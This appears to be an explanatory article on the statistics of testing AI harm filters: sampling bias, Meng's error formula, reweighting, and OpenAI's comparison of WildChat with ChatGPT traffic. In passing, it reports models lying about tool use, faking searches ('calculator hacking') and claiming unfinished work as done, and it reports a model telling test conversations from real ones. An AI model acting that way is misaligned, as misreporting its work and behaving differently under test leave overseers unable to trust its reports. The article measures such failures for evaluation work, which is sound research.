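Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* advises caution with statistical corrections and suggests giving the definitive test to a random sample of participants. Lin and colleagues could have done this by reading a random 500 of the 4,668 messages that their screening removed and they presumed harmless. If they had found no toxic ones, the true share of toxic messages would probably be below 0.6%, or 28 messages.

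### Complaints, reports and appeals

In a live product, complaints often determine which conversations reviewers see. Kawano and colleagues note that conversations selected because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention are usually not a probability sample.

Private chats make the problem worse, because the person best placed to report a harmful reply may be the one who asked for it. A pupil has reason to complain when the filter blocks a chemistry question, but not when it lets through the weapon-making instructions they asked for. If 90% of complaints are about wrongful blocks, the filter might be too strict, or it might be missing many harmful requests that nobody reports.

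Complaints can still set limits on a filter's error rates. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts, promises that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong, and later reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, regardless of who chose to appeal, so the platform broke its promise. It could have kept the promise only if more than 36% of the reversals weren't real corrections, for example because it restored posts as a goodwill gesture.

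The same reasoning gives an upper limit on recall. Suppose the homework helper's filter flags 1,000 messages in March, and the company reverses 50 of those flags after appeals. Teachers also report messages that the filter missed, and reviewers confirm that 250 of them were harmful. At most 950 flags were correct, and the filter missed at least 250 harmful messages, so recall can't be higher than 950 / 1,200, or 79%. Any further confirmed reports of messages missed in March would lower that limit.

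This works only if the reversals and reports concern messages from March, and reviewers apply the same policy to the same evidence as the filter. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, present only theory, with no tests on real records. Their bounds are also one-sided. If nobody reported a missed message, the upper bound on recall would be 100%, and the company couldn't tell from it whether the filter worked.

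### Ratings from users

Ratings that users provide for free can serve as labels, but the users who give them may not be typical. In their PRISM exercise, Kawano and colleagues sampled rejected replies at nearly twice the rate of picked ones. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants gave an average of 81.7 to the replies they picked and 54.1 to those they rejected.

For example, if participants picked two in every five replies, the true average rating would be 65.1, but the sample average would be about 61.4, or 3.7 points too low.

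As with the pupils' donated conversations, collecting more ratings would shrink the margin of error but not that gap. With the biased samples, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average less often as the samples grew. When the researchers instead sampled at random, raising the share of rated replies from 10% to 20% cut the typical error for a group of conversations from 2.5 points to 1.7.

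Adding a language model's predictions of the ratings didn't remove the bias, because those predictions differed by only about 5 points between picked and rejected replies, compared with 28 points for the real ratings.

### What a correction for sparse feedback assumes

Most chatbot users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and unhappy users may be more likely to click than others. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the true share of satisfactory replies. The method begins with post-stratification by topic.

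Weighting by topic doesn't remove the bias if dissatisfied users are more likely than satisfied ones to respond within each topic. Suppose a topic has 1,000 conversations, with 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. These counts would result if 40% of the replies were good and 10% of all users responded. They would also result if 80% of the replies were good, and 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users responded. The clicks alone can't show which explanation is right.

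Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add assumptions about how people respond. They start by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users leave feedback and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, but let both figures vary in the model. They tested the method on a public dataset of model replies, counting a reply as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, and simulated which users would leave feedback.

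In the main test, 62.5% of replies were good. The plain average of the feedback was 26.2%. Weighting by topic raised the estimate to 36.4%, and the full method gave 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. The researchers also varied how much more likely dissatisfied users could be to respond.

| Highest response ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | Error of plain average, in points | Error of full method, in points |
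|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The correction greatly improved the estimate when dissatisfied users were much more likely to respond than satisfied users, but made it worse when both groups responded equally often. An operator who doesn't know which situation applies can't tell from the clicks whether the correction is helping.

The test also favored the method. In the simulation, the response rate for satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12%, so its average matched the 7% that the model assumed. The simulation also met the method's assumptions that, within a topic, only the quality of a reply affects whether the user responds, and that users rate honestly. It left out the 49% of replies that didn't fit any topic, so the estimates cover only the other 51%.

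Ratings are also a poor test of a harm filter because a thumbs-up records satisfaction rather than safety. A pupil who wanted a harmful answer and got one may rate it highly, so even a perfect correction wouldn't give the filter's recall. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the corrected estimate against a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged. If the homework helper's staff drew that set at random and labelled it under the harm policy, they could estimate the filter's error rates without using the ratings.

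## Measuring how far a dataset is from deployed traffic

A tester who knows how researchers selected a dataset can often guess whether its results are too high or too low, but finding out by how much is harder. Statisticians have an exact formula for the error, but one of its terms depends on data outside the sample. OpenAI has such data for ChatGPT, and in 2026 it used them to check how well a public dataset predicts what happens there.

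### An exact formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of a sample average is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the sample average minus the population average. Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample.

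To derive the formula, let R be 1 for every item in the sample and 0 for the rest of the population, and let G be the outcome. The sample average equals the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct.

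The formula also gives an effective sample size. A simple random sample of n items has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting that equal to the error above gives

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election. He estimates very roughly that the polls before the vote reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He uses a large online election survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. The effective sample size is then 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400.

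A small difference in behavior can produce such a correlation. If half of eligible voters supported Trump, a poll answered by 0.95% of his supporters and 1.05% of everyone else would have it. The usual margin of error is about 0.06 percentage points for 2.3 million people and about 5 points for 400. Meng calculated the correlation from unweighted answers, and pollsters normally weight theirs, so published polls may have been more accurate than this.

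### A million chat logs worth ten random messages

Suppose a chatbot's users send 100 billion messages, about 40 days of traffic at 2.5 billion a day, and a tester has logs of one million of them. Of all the messages, 1% are harmful, but in the logs the share is 4.15%. The sampled fraction is 0.00001, so the middle term of the formula is about 316. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. The error is 0.0315, so

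ρ = 0.0315 / (316 × 0.0995) ≈ 0.001

effective sample size ≈ 0.00001 / 0.001² = 10

The logs estimate prevalence about as accurately as ten random messages would, and nine times out of ten, those ten would include no harmful message. A tester who treated the million logs as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.04 percentage points, when the actual error is more than 3 percentage points.

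| Harmful share of the logs | How much likelier a harmful message was to be logged | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1.1 times | 0.00003 | 9,900 |
| 2% | 2 times | 0.0003 | 99 |
| 4.15% | 4.3 times | 0.001 | 10 |

The correlations look tiny because the logs are such a small part of the traffic. In the PRISM exercise in the first section, the correlation was about 0.03. Here, the same correlation would mean that about 95% of the logged messages were harmful. Meng suggests borrowing a plausible correlation from a similar dataset whose true error later became known. That works between two elections with similar polls, but it would mislead a tester if the two chat datasets covered very different fractions of their traffic. The ratio in the second column is safer to reuse.

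When the sample is a very small part of the population, the effective sample size is σ² divided by the squared error. The formula doesn't include the number of logs, so ten million logs with the same skew would still be no more informative than ten random messages.

The formula also applies to a filter's error rates. Recall, for example, is an average over the harmful messages. The million logs contain 41,500 harmful messages, but if a filter's true recall is 80% and the logs give 90%, the effective sample size is 0.16 / 0.01, or 16. Recall from these logs could still be accurate if harmful messages were 4.3 times as likely to be logged as harmless ones, regardless of how hard they were to catch. Prevalence would still be badly wrong. Meng makes the general point that a dataset can be very good for one purpose and useless for another.

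Nobody can calculate the correlation from the sample alone, because R is 1 for everything in it. Meng could calculate it for the election only because officials later counted the votes. A company's own log is the closest equivalent to a vote count for chat data.

### How OpenAI compared WildChat with production traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method called deployment simulation. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that message. An unreleased OpenAI model then writes the next reply, and GPT-5 Thinking grades it for 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the predicted rate for the new model. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real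 traffic and compare the two rates.

To test whether outsiders could do this without OpenAI's logs, the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024.

Williams and colleagues measure a prediction's error by dividing the larger of the predicted and true rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 bad replies per 100,000, predictions of 5 and 20 are both twofold errors. The average error was 2.44-fold for predictions made from WildChat and 1.75-fold for those made from recent production data. If a prediction made from WildChat is that 10 replies in 100,000 will contain hateful content, a typical true figure would be about 4 or 24.

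*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, reports a wider version of the test, with five models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude (about 11-fold) of the actual rate. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so WildChat data could be used to separate common failures from rare ones. An 11-fold error is still too large for most decisions about a filter, because a prediction of 10 per 100,000 would be compatible with an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

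The blog's figures look worse than the paper's partly because the paper's 2.44-fold is an average, while the blog's 11-fold is the limit that only one prediction in 20 exceeds. The blog also adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and Sheahan and Carroll say this is why some numbers differ. For misalignment categories, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, the average error was 3.6-fold in the blog and 2.5-fold in the paper, so WildChat probably predicted the two added models less well. The categories also differ slightly. For example, only the blog includes biological risks, and only the paper includes sexual content involving minors.

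### Where the predictions failed

Sheahan and Carroll identify the six categories most related to agents, models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, since 95% of all predictions were off by no more than a factor of 11.

WildChat contains few conversations in which such failures could occur. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The 2.44-fold error is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error an operator would get by using WildChat to test a filter that monitors a coding agent. The actual error could be far larger. The comparison figures also come from ChatGPT, where agent work is much rarer than in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

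Predictions based on recent production data also had some large errors. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual figure was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own traffic, so the conversations no longer differed from deployed ones. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

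This second problem mainly affects tests of output filters, because an input filter can be tested on stored messages without generating new replies. Even if the old prompts are perfectly representative, the replies a current model writes to them in a laboratory may differ from the replies it writes in the product.

Predicting which of two models would do better was harder than the average errors suggest. Predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat worked much better for ranking models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to identify anything wrong in the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. Neither ranking comes from production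 traffic, so both could be wrong in the same way.

### Adversarial prompts as a comparison

Williams and colleagues also compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real production messages selected for difficulty because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Simulation with recent production data correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

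Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the test prompts. The researchers counted these ties as wrong. They are real failures, because the test missed changes of up to 18-fold, but they show a lack of sensitive prompts on one topic more than a general inability to predict. In the other ten cases, Challenging Prompts was right 7 times and the alternative 9 times. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the totals were 16 and 20.

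The rates differed much more in level than in direction. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the Challenging Prompts about hate, nearly 150 times the 0.039% of its production replies that contained hateful content. To estimate an absolute rate from such prompts, an operator has to know how earlier results on them related to real traffic. Williams and colleagues fitted that relationship on three earlier models and estimated a rate of 0.019% for hate, about half the true rate, while the simulation gave 0.025%.

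For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried an even simpler method, which was to assume that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. This did about as well as simulation, which was better in 11 of 20 categories but had no better average score. Simulation helped mainly where rates changed a lot. For an operator whose product and users haven't changed, last month's measured rate may be a better guide than a new test on someone else's conversations.

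### What OpenAI's logs leave out

OpenAI's production data are themselves a selected sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, and requests that other companies' software sent directly to the models. They also excluded Codex, except in a separate experiment, and all conversations with attached files, because their software couldn't process them.

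Several of these exclusions could affect estimates of harm. People may choose Temporary Chats for subjects they don't want on record, and someone asking about a medical report may well attach it. The researchers accept that their rates best describe the traffic left after filtering. Comparing predictions with later production data can't reveal the effect of the exclusions, since both leave out the same traffic. Similarly, if the grader overlooks some kind of bad reply, the predicted and production rates will both be too low, and the prediction will still look accurate.

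Storing most of the traffic limits how much a log can overestimate the prevalence of a rare harm, but the log can still miss the harm entirely. Suppose the homework helper stores 80% of its conversations, and 1% of all conversations are harmful. If the log includes every harmful conversation, the prevalence in the log is 1.25%. If every harmful conversation is in the missing 20%, the prevalence in the log is 0%.

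The dates of a sample also matter. The four samples of production traffic run from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of bad replies varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods to even out seasonal effects, but concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

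Test data taken from production can still be unrepresentative. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) uses a moderation test set from a real product's safety system, but 934 of the 1,500 examples are risky. The paper states this mix isn't an estimate of how often risky content occurs in the traffic.

### What carries over to filters

OpenAI's study measured how often models behave badly, not any filter's recall, false-positive rate or precision, so a tester can't cite it as evidence that a filter's score on WildChat will hold in deployment.

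One result applies fairly directly to output filters, because the study predicted the share of replies with disallowed content, which is the prevalence for an output filter. Disallowed sexual content appeared in about 110 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, or 0.11%. This is close to the 0.1% prevalence at which the filter in the earlier table had a precision of 8%. A tester who estimated that prevalence from WildChat and was wrong by the average factor of 2.44 would expect a precision of 4% if the estimate was too low, or 18% if it was too high.

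Prevalence alone doesn't determine a filter's recall, which also depends on which kinds of harmful conversation the dataset contains. An average over 20 categories also doesn't show how a filter would do on any one of them. The study's results make it more plausible that old public chats resemble current ones in some useful ways, and they give testers reason to be especially doubtful about agents.

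### The nearest tests of filters

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an equivalent test. The researchers, from Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, compared a system that checks both the user's message and the model's reply with one that checks only the reply. They used 1,250 hand-written prompts, 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, and 150,454 inputs from two days of production traffic. The table shows wrongful blocks (harmless prompts that ended in a block) as a share of all turns.

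| Measure | What the system checks | Hand-written | ToxicChat | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns blocked | Both | 52.08% | 14.04% | 0.149% |
| | Reply only | 9.60% | 4.07% | 0.114% |
| Wrongful blocks | Both | 5.20% | 3.01% | 0.118% |
| | Reply only | 2.08% | 1.43% | 0.093% |
| Harmful share of replies shown | Both | 2.00% | 0.23% | 0.079% |
| | Reply only | 2.65% | 0.65% | 0.080% |

Hu and colleagues note that every change was in the same direction in production as on the two test sets, but this is weaker support than it sounds. A system that checks both texts blocks everything the reply check alone would block, so dropping the input check can't increase total or wrongful blocks on any data. The third measure could have gone either way, but in production it changed by only about two replies, from roughly 118 to 120.

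The sizes of the changes were different in production. Checking only replies cut wrongful blocks by 60% on the hand-written prompts and 52% on ToxicChat, but by 21% in production. The make-up of the blocked turns differed even more. With the reply check alone, harmless prompts accounted for 22% of blocked turns on the hand-written set, 35% on ToxicChat and 81% in production. Some of those blocks may have been right, because a harmless prompt can get a harmful reply. Still, an operator who relied on the hand-written set would greatly underestimate how often blocked users had sent harmless prompts.

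The comparison has other weaknesses. Hu and colleagues used a different filter for ToxicChat, so both the filter and the data changed. Privacy rules barred people from reading the production conversations, and an automatic grader labeled them without any human check. The researchers didn't report recall in production.

Two papers on Polish filters give opposite results about which filter looks better. *Bielik Guard* (2026) tested several filters on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. The paper's own filter flagged 2.83% of the prompts, and 77.7% of those flags were correct. The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 19.37%, and 11.4% of those flags were correct. Each filter therefore flagged about 66 prompts correctly, but Qwen3Guard raised over 500 false alarms, while the paper's own filter raised 19. Annotators read only flagged prompts and judged each under the policy of the filter that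 had flagged it, so the results can't show how many harmful prompts either filter missed.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish filter, tests on sets where 43.7% or all of the examples are harmful. Filters that flag a wide range of content have high recall and F1 on these sets, but the paper warns that the ranking of filters doesn't transfer between them and real prompts. Prevalence alone could produce most of this difference. If Qwen3Guard had a recall of 90% and kept its false-positive rate of about 17%, its precision would be 80% on the set that is 43.7% harmful.

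None of these three papers includes a true equivalent of OpenAI's test, which would measure the same filter's recall and false-positive rate on a public dataset and on a random sample of deployed traffic, both labeled under the same policy.

### Checking for differences without labels

An operator with logs but no labels can still check whether a dataset looks like the traffic, for example by testing whether a classifier can tell the two sources apart, as Fomin's could with public datasets. If the classifier is right half the time on an even mix, it has detected no difference.

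Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked how easily a model can tell tests from deployed traffic. They gave GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. The tests included coding tasks and scenarios meant to tempt a model into deception, so the result doesn't show how easily a model can recognize the usual test sets for harm filters.

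In the experiment with Codex, the researchers had to simulate the responses of tools such as file systems. They showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the model mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code and other records, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

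Passing such a check is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose 1% of the traffic is harmful and the dataset contains no harmful conversations, but the two are otherwise identical. Even a perfect classifier would name the right source only 50.5% of the time, because 99% of the traffic is just like the dataset. The dataset would be almost indistinguishable from the traffic but useless for measuring recall.

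Failing the check doesn't show that a filter's score is wrong, either, because the classifier may have relied on something that doesn't affect the filter. An operator can test differences such as language, topic or length one at a time to see whether the filter's error rate changes with them.

### How conversation length can break a filter

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how much one such difference, prompt length, can matter. The team at Google DeepMind built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on both short and very long prompts. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit.

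| Filter | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False positives, short | False positives, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe the team selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
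| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

On short prompts, the five filters look similar. On long ones, two miss nearly every attack and one flags most harmless requests.

Both failures follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a probe gives each token in a harmful request a score of 10 and every other token a score of −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. A 100-token prompt containing a 50-token harmful request averages 4.5. A 900,000-token prompt containing the same request averages almost −1, so the probe doesn't flag it. Using the highest score avoids this dilution, but gives a long harmless prompt more chances to trigger the probe by accident. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, the false-positive rate would be 0.01% for 100 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

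Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by adding code from public repositories to short requests. The long harmless prompts contain the same requests as the short harmless ones, so the added code raised the false-positive rate from 1.1% to 82.1%. The long attacks use different requests from the short ones, so that comparison is less exact, but a jump from 10% to 88% is probably too large for the different requests to explain. Real long conversations may be less extreme, since most people's documents and chat histories are far shorter than 900,000 tokens. The results don't show at what length the attention probe starts to fail.

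A test on ToxicChat, which contains only first messages, would be very unlikely to reveal either defect. How much such a defect matters depends on the traffic. If 2% of the attacks on a product were as long as those in Google's test, the attention probe would miss about 12% of all attacks. If 30% were that long, it would miss a third. The same change would make almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A dataset of short prompts could therefore be adequate for testing one filter and badly misleading for another.

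## Reweighting a dataset to match deployed traffic

Post-stratification can help when a dataset has too many conversations of one kind and too few of another, provided the tester can sort conversations into the right groups and knows each group's share of the traffic.

### Post-stratification step by step

To post-stratify a filter's score, a tester chooses groups, finds each group's share of the target population, computes the score within each group, and averages the results using those shares:

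weighted score = sum over all groups of (share of the target population × score in the group)

A characteristic is worth grouping by if it affects both which conversations entered the dataset and how often the filter is wrong. If a demo's data is nearly all in English and the filter misses more harmful messages in Spanish, weighting by language removes some of the bias. If the filter did equally well in both languages, weighting would make the score noisier without changing its expected value.

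The tester can't group messages by the filter's own verdict. Recall is 100% among the harmful messages the filter flags and 0% among those it misses, so reweighting would require knowing what share of deployed harmful messages the filter flags, which is the recall the tester is trying to find.

The shares also have to match the metric. The tester needs each group's share of harmful traffic to reweight recall, and each group's share of harmless traffic to reweight the false-positive rate.

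Suppose the company behind the homework helper tests its filter on 1,000 harmful messages from a public demo, most of them sexual. Pupils' harmful messages are more often about self-harm or violence.

| Group | Messages | Share of dataset | Share of deployed harmful traffic | Recall | Weight per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 880 | 88% | 30% | 95% | 0.34 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 6% | 40% | 60% | 6.67 |
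| Violence | 60 | 6% | 30% | 50% | 5.00 |

unweighted recall = 0.88 × 95% + 0.06 × 60% + 0.06 × 50% = 90.2%

weighted recall = 0.30 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% + 0.30 × 50% = 67.5%

On the school's traffic, the filter would miss about a third of harmful messages instead of a tenth. The tester can also do this calculation with the weights in the last column. Each message gets a weight equal to its group's deployed share divided by the group's share of the dataset, and the tester takes a weighted average over all 1,000 messages.

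### What weighting does to the margin of error

The weighted figure depends heavily on 120 messages, so it is much less certain. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about half the usual margin of error. For the unweighted recall it is about 0.9 percentage points. For the weighted recall, the tester adds up the variance from each group:

variance = sum over all groups of (deployed share² × recall × (1 − recall) / messages in the group)

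The self-harm group contributes 0.00064 to the variance, the violence group 0.00038, and the sexual group 0.000005. The square root of the total gives a standard error of about 3.2 points. Labeling another 180 messages in each of the two small groups, self-harm and violence, would halve the standard error, while labeling ten times as many sexual messages would leave it at 3.2 points.

A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives a quick estimate of this loss from the weights alone:

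effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 4,269, so the effective sample size is about 234. A simple random sample of 234 messages would have a standard error of 3.1 points, close to the 3.2 above. The two differ slightly because the formula treats results as equally variable in every group. The formula also doesn't account for clustering, so if five people wrote the 60 self-harm messages, the true uncertainty would be larger.

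Weighting is worthwhile in this example because it removes a bias of nearly 23 points and adds only a few points of noise. If the unweighted figure had been only two points too high, its total error would typically have been about 2.2 points, and weighting would have made the estimate worse.

### When a group is empty

Suppose the dataset contains only the first message of each conversation, but a fifth of the school's harmful requests emerge over several messages. Those requests are an empty group. If the other three groups divide the remaining 80% as before, then

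recall = 0.8 × 67.5% + 0.2 × recall in the empty group

The filter might catch none of the requests in the empty group or all of them, so overall recall could be anywhere from 54% to 74%. Reweighting can't narrow this range, because it only changes how much existing messages count. Allowing for sampling error in the other groups widens the range to roughly 49% to 79%.

A tester who drops the empty group and reports 67.5% assumes that recall in that group equals the average elsewhere. A tester who merges it with the violence group assumes its recall is 50%, which gives 64% overall. Either assumption might be right, but the data doesn't support either. If the engineers had good reason to think the filter catches between 20% and 60% of requests in the empty group, overall recall would be between 58% and 66%.

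A group with no examples in the dataset can make a false-positive rate even more uncertain. If the dataset leaves out a fifth of harmless traffic and the false-positive rate on the rest is 1%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%.

Economists use the same reasoning for people who don't answer polls. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that recent US election polls often have response rates below 2%. It describes an analysis that puts support for Donald Trump at 54.4%, assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents. Without that assumption, a 2% response rate means his support could be anywhere from 1.1% to 99.1%. Pollsters report much narrower intervals because they make the assumption. A tester who weights demo data without any labels from the traffic makes the same assumption.

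### Raking, for when only the totals are known

Post-stratification by both language and topic requires the share of traffic in every combination, such as health questions in Spanish. Usage reports often give totals for language and topic separately. Raking needs only these separate totals. It adjusts the weights to match one set, then the other, and repeats until both match.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmless messages and knows that 40% of harmless traffic is in Spanish and 30% concerns health.

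| | English, everyday | English, health | Spanish, everyday | Spanish, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 700 | 200 | 90 | 10 |
| After matching language | 467 | 133 | 360 | 40 |
| After matching topic | 395 | 231 | 305 | 69 |
| After repeating until both match | 375 | 225 | 325 | 75 |

After raking, the ten Spanish health messages in the dataset represent 75 of every 1,000 messages. The language and topic totals alone are consistent with any number from 0 to 300. Raking gives 75 because it preserves the association between language and topic in the dataset, where Spanish speakers rarely asked about health. If the filter wrongly flagged 20% of Spanish health messages and 1% of everything else, the raked false-positive rate would be 2.4%, but the actual rate would be 6.7% if every health question in the traffic were in Spanish.

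The choice of characteristics to weight by may matter more than the weighting method. When Pew Research Center compared nine online opt-in surveys, the sample with the lowest average bias had been weighted by party, ideology, voter registration and internet use as well as basic demographics. Pew also describes two studies in which weighting by demographics often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes increased it. A tester who weights by language and country because they are easy to record could get the same result.

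### Many small groups and the Xbox polls

Finer groups make it more plausible that the cases within each one are alike, but they leave fewer cases per group. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, for example, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues grouped respondents to the 2012 Xbox surveys by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This gave 176,256 combinations for 345,858 people, an average of fewer than two people per combination.

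The researchers solved this problem using multilevel regression with post-stratification. A regression model first estimated the vote in each group from the group's characteristics, using data from similar groups when a group had few respondents. The researchers then weighted each estimate by the group's share of voters in the 2008 exit poll.

The unadjusted answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, partly because 65% of respondents were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19% of voters. After the adjustment, the estimate on the day before the election was off by 0.6 points, and the state estimates were off by an average of 2.5 points. Pollsters could have made this estimate before the vote, since it used only the 2008 exit poll, but the researchers published it after they knew who had won.

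Kawano and colleagues use a related model for evaluating AI systems and give a formula for how much an estimate relies on other groups:

estimate = γ × group's own score + (1 − γ) × score predicted from other groups

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own score, and σ² measures how much true scores vary around the predictions. Suppose a filter catches 4 of 10 Spanish messages about self-harm, but its results on similar groups predict a recall of 70%. The sampling variance is 0.4 × 0.6 / 10, or 0.024. If true recalls typically differ from the predictions by 10 points, σ² is 0.01, which makes γ about 0.29 and the estimate 61%.

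This estimate is steadier than a figure based on ten messages. But if the filter really is poor at Spanish messages about self-harm, the estimate understates the problem. For a group with no messages, γ is zero and the estimate is just the prediction. Software will still report a number for that group, so a tester should check how many real cases it is based on.

### Why the Xbox adjustment worked

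Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, used the Xbox data to show how much the choice of groups matters. Support for Barack Obama fell six points in the four days after the first presidential debate when they weighted by demographics alone, but only two or three when they also weighted by party. Most of the apparent drop occurred because Democrats had become less likely to take the poll, which weighting by demographics did not fully correct.

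According to *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), some survey practitioners who criticized the Xbox work held that no good adjustment is possible for a nonprobability sample.

A newer study, Metrick and Wang's *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026), supports part of their case. It applied the same method to a large US election survey, with 26,951 confirmed voters in 2020 and 22,061 in 2024. It grouped voters by age, gender, race and education within each congressional district, and its model also accounted for how the district had voted before. Its estimates of the Republican share were still 16 to 18 points too low on average.

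In 2020, the odds of a Republican voter appearing in the sample were about 0.6 times those of a Democratic voter. That ratio would turn an even split into 37.5% Republican, an error of 12.5 points, so it probably explains most of the miss. Simplifications in the model, such as treating age, race and education as unrelated within a district, may account for some of the rest. Unlike the Xbox researchers, Metrick and Wang didn't group respondents by their own party or past vote.

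A tester therefore needs a variable that predicts a filter's mistakes about as well as party affiliation predicts votes. Topic is probably too weak a predictor. How openly a message states its purpose might be a better one, but a tester would need to measure it in both the traffic and the dataset.

Metrick and Wang also tried to correct the remaining bias by fitting a two-number correction to the 2020 errors and applying it unchanged to 2024. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true result in 98.2% of districts, although an average error of 1.7 points remained. An operator could do the same by labeling a random sample of traffic once, measuring the reweighted score's error against that sample, and applying the same correction to later tests. This would work only while the bias stayed stable, and two elections are weak evidence that it does, even for voters.

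### Weights from a classifier

An operator with unlabeled traffic can also get weights without defining groups. The operator mixes equal numbers of conversations from the dataset and the traffic, then trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a conversation came from the traffic. Each conversation in the dataset gets the weight

weight = p / (1 − p)

If a kind of conversation makes up 4% of the traffic and 1% of the dataset, four in five of its examples in an equal mix of the two come from the traffic. The classifier should give these examples a probability of 0.8 of coming from the traffic, so their weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which is also the ratio of the two shares. Survey researchers call this propensity weighting.

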